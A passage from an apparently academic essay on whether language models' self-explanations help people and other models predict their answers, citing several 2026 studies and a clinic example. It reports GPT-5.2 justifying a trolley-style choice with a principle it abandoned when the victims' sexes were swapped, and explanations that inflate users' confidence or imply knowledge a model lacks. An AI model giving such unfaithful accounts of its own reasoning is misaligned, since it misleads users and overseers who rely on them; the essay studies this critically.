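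Some explanations do harm that averages don't show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 6.4% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to say whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive on.

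Explanationists and pragmatists can agree that this explanation fails, because it seems to be false and leads to a false inference. They should disagree about another result. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations were almost as useful, with the gain falling from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models. Mayne and colleagues emphasize the difference, which suggests that models have some private knowledge of how they reach their answers. But around nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on such knowledge. A borrowed explanation can describe what produced the first model's answer only by coincidence or because the two models work alike, yet it helps people predict, which is enough for a pragmatist. A good score on this test is therefore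 weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

The questions were also favourable. Most were tables of medical, financial or personnel data turned into sentences, so the models were working with recognizable features, and a toy surrogate might have imitated them fairly well. The gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas like the one with the car. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested different tasks and found that explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, did not improve the predictions of any of five language models. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models' confident, specific claims about what would change their answers were often wrong.

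### When a person does the predicting

The predictor in all these results was a language model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, first without its explanation of the first answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance.

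Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement, but for a lay user the more important result is that participants felt much surer of guesses that were hardly any more accurate. Self-explanations therefore seem to produce the same illusion as the diagrams and charts that people rate highly but learn little from.

The participants' notes show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also settled the follow-up question, but helped little when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. On questions that altered a basic assumption, such as replacing a king with a president, people were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than tossing a coin. Explanations sometimes misled people. One participant read that carrying mail was less dangerous than certain other jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous,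 and abandoned a correct guess.

Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation. In Hong and Roth's tests, a weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The comparison is inexact because the models could decline to guess. On questions with two possible answers, a language model's guesses matched people's only about 60% of the time. This seriously limits what the larger study can show about lay people, since its predictors may have used information in the explanations that a person would miss.

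A user can often avoid relying on the explanation. Suppose Rosa pastes her medical record into a chatbot, which tells her that she is at high risk of diabetes because of her cholesterol. She could test this by opening a new conversation and pasting in the record with the cholesterol entry changed to normal and the rest of the wording the same, as the clinic did with the forest. This would be better than asking the chatbot whether normal cholesterol would change its answer, because the reply would be another self-explanation. She would have to repeat the test a few times, since the answers can vary.

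### Language models as narrators of other models

A language model can also put another model's explanation into plain words, as the tool built by Dwiyanti and colleagues does for SHAP's charts. Like Páez, they cite Strevens and Khalifa, and they take understanding to rely on the ability to construct and assess explanations, but they only asked people how well they thought they had understood. Their earlier survey also recorded only opinions. In it, people preferred charts with a written summary to charts alone, which Dwiyanti and colleagues described as improved comprehension.

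One of the texts their tool produced shows why opinions are not enough. In it, a patient reads that a high level of the enzyme GGT raised her predicted risk and that the level is "possibly due to alcohol use". The liver model had only blood tests and demographic data, none of which recorded whether she drank. The remark may be medically sound, but a patient could easily mistake it for something the model had detected, and find the explanation clearer because of it.

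Dialogue might do better than a fixed text. Páez expects "dialogical explanations" to be among the simple methods that give lay people a basic understanding, and Vlases and Morrison's proposed chatbot would find out what a patient wants to know. Afroogh and colleagues report that Hoffman reviewed 34 explanation systems and found that those that adapt to the user in an exchange contribute most to making sense of a model and are the least used. None of this shows that people who talk to a narrator can predict the underlying model's output any better. As Zhong (2026) argues in *GFGE*, whether someone has understood an explanation is an empirical question, which presenting the information does not settle. The two-phase test would suit narrators well. A clinic could ask patients to predict the forest's label for altered records before and after they talk to the chatbot.

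Conversation also makes explanations harder to check in advance. The clinic can test one printed diagram on a sample of patients and then give it to everyone, but a chatbot will tell each patient something different. It would be safer to connect the chatbot to the forest, so that when Rosa asks about her cholesterol, it runs the altered record through the forest and reports the label. A chatbot that has only her SHAP values would have to guess, and would sound just as confident.
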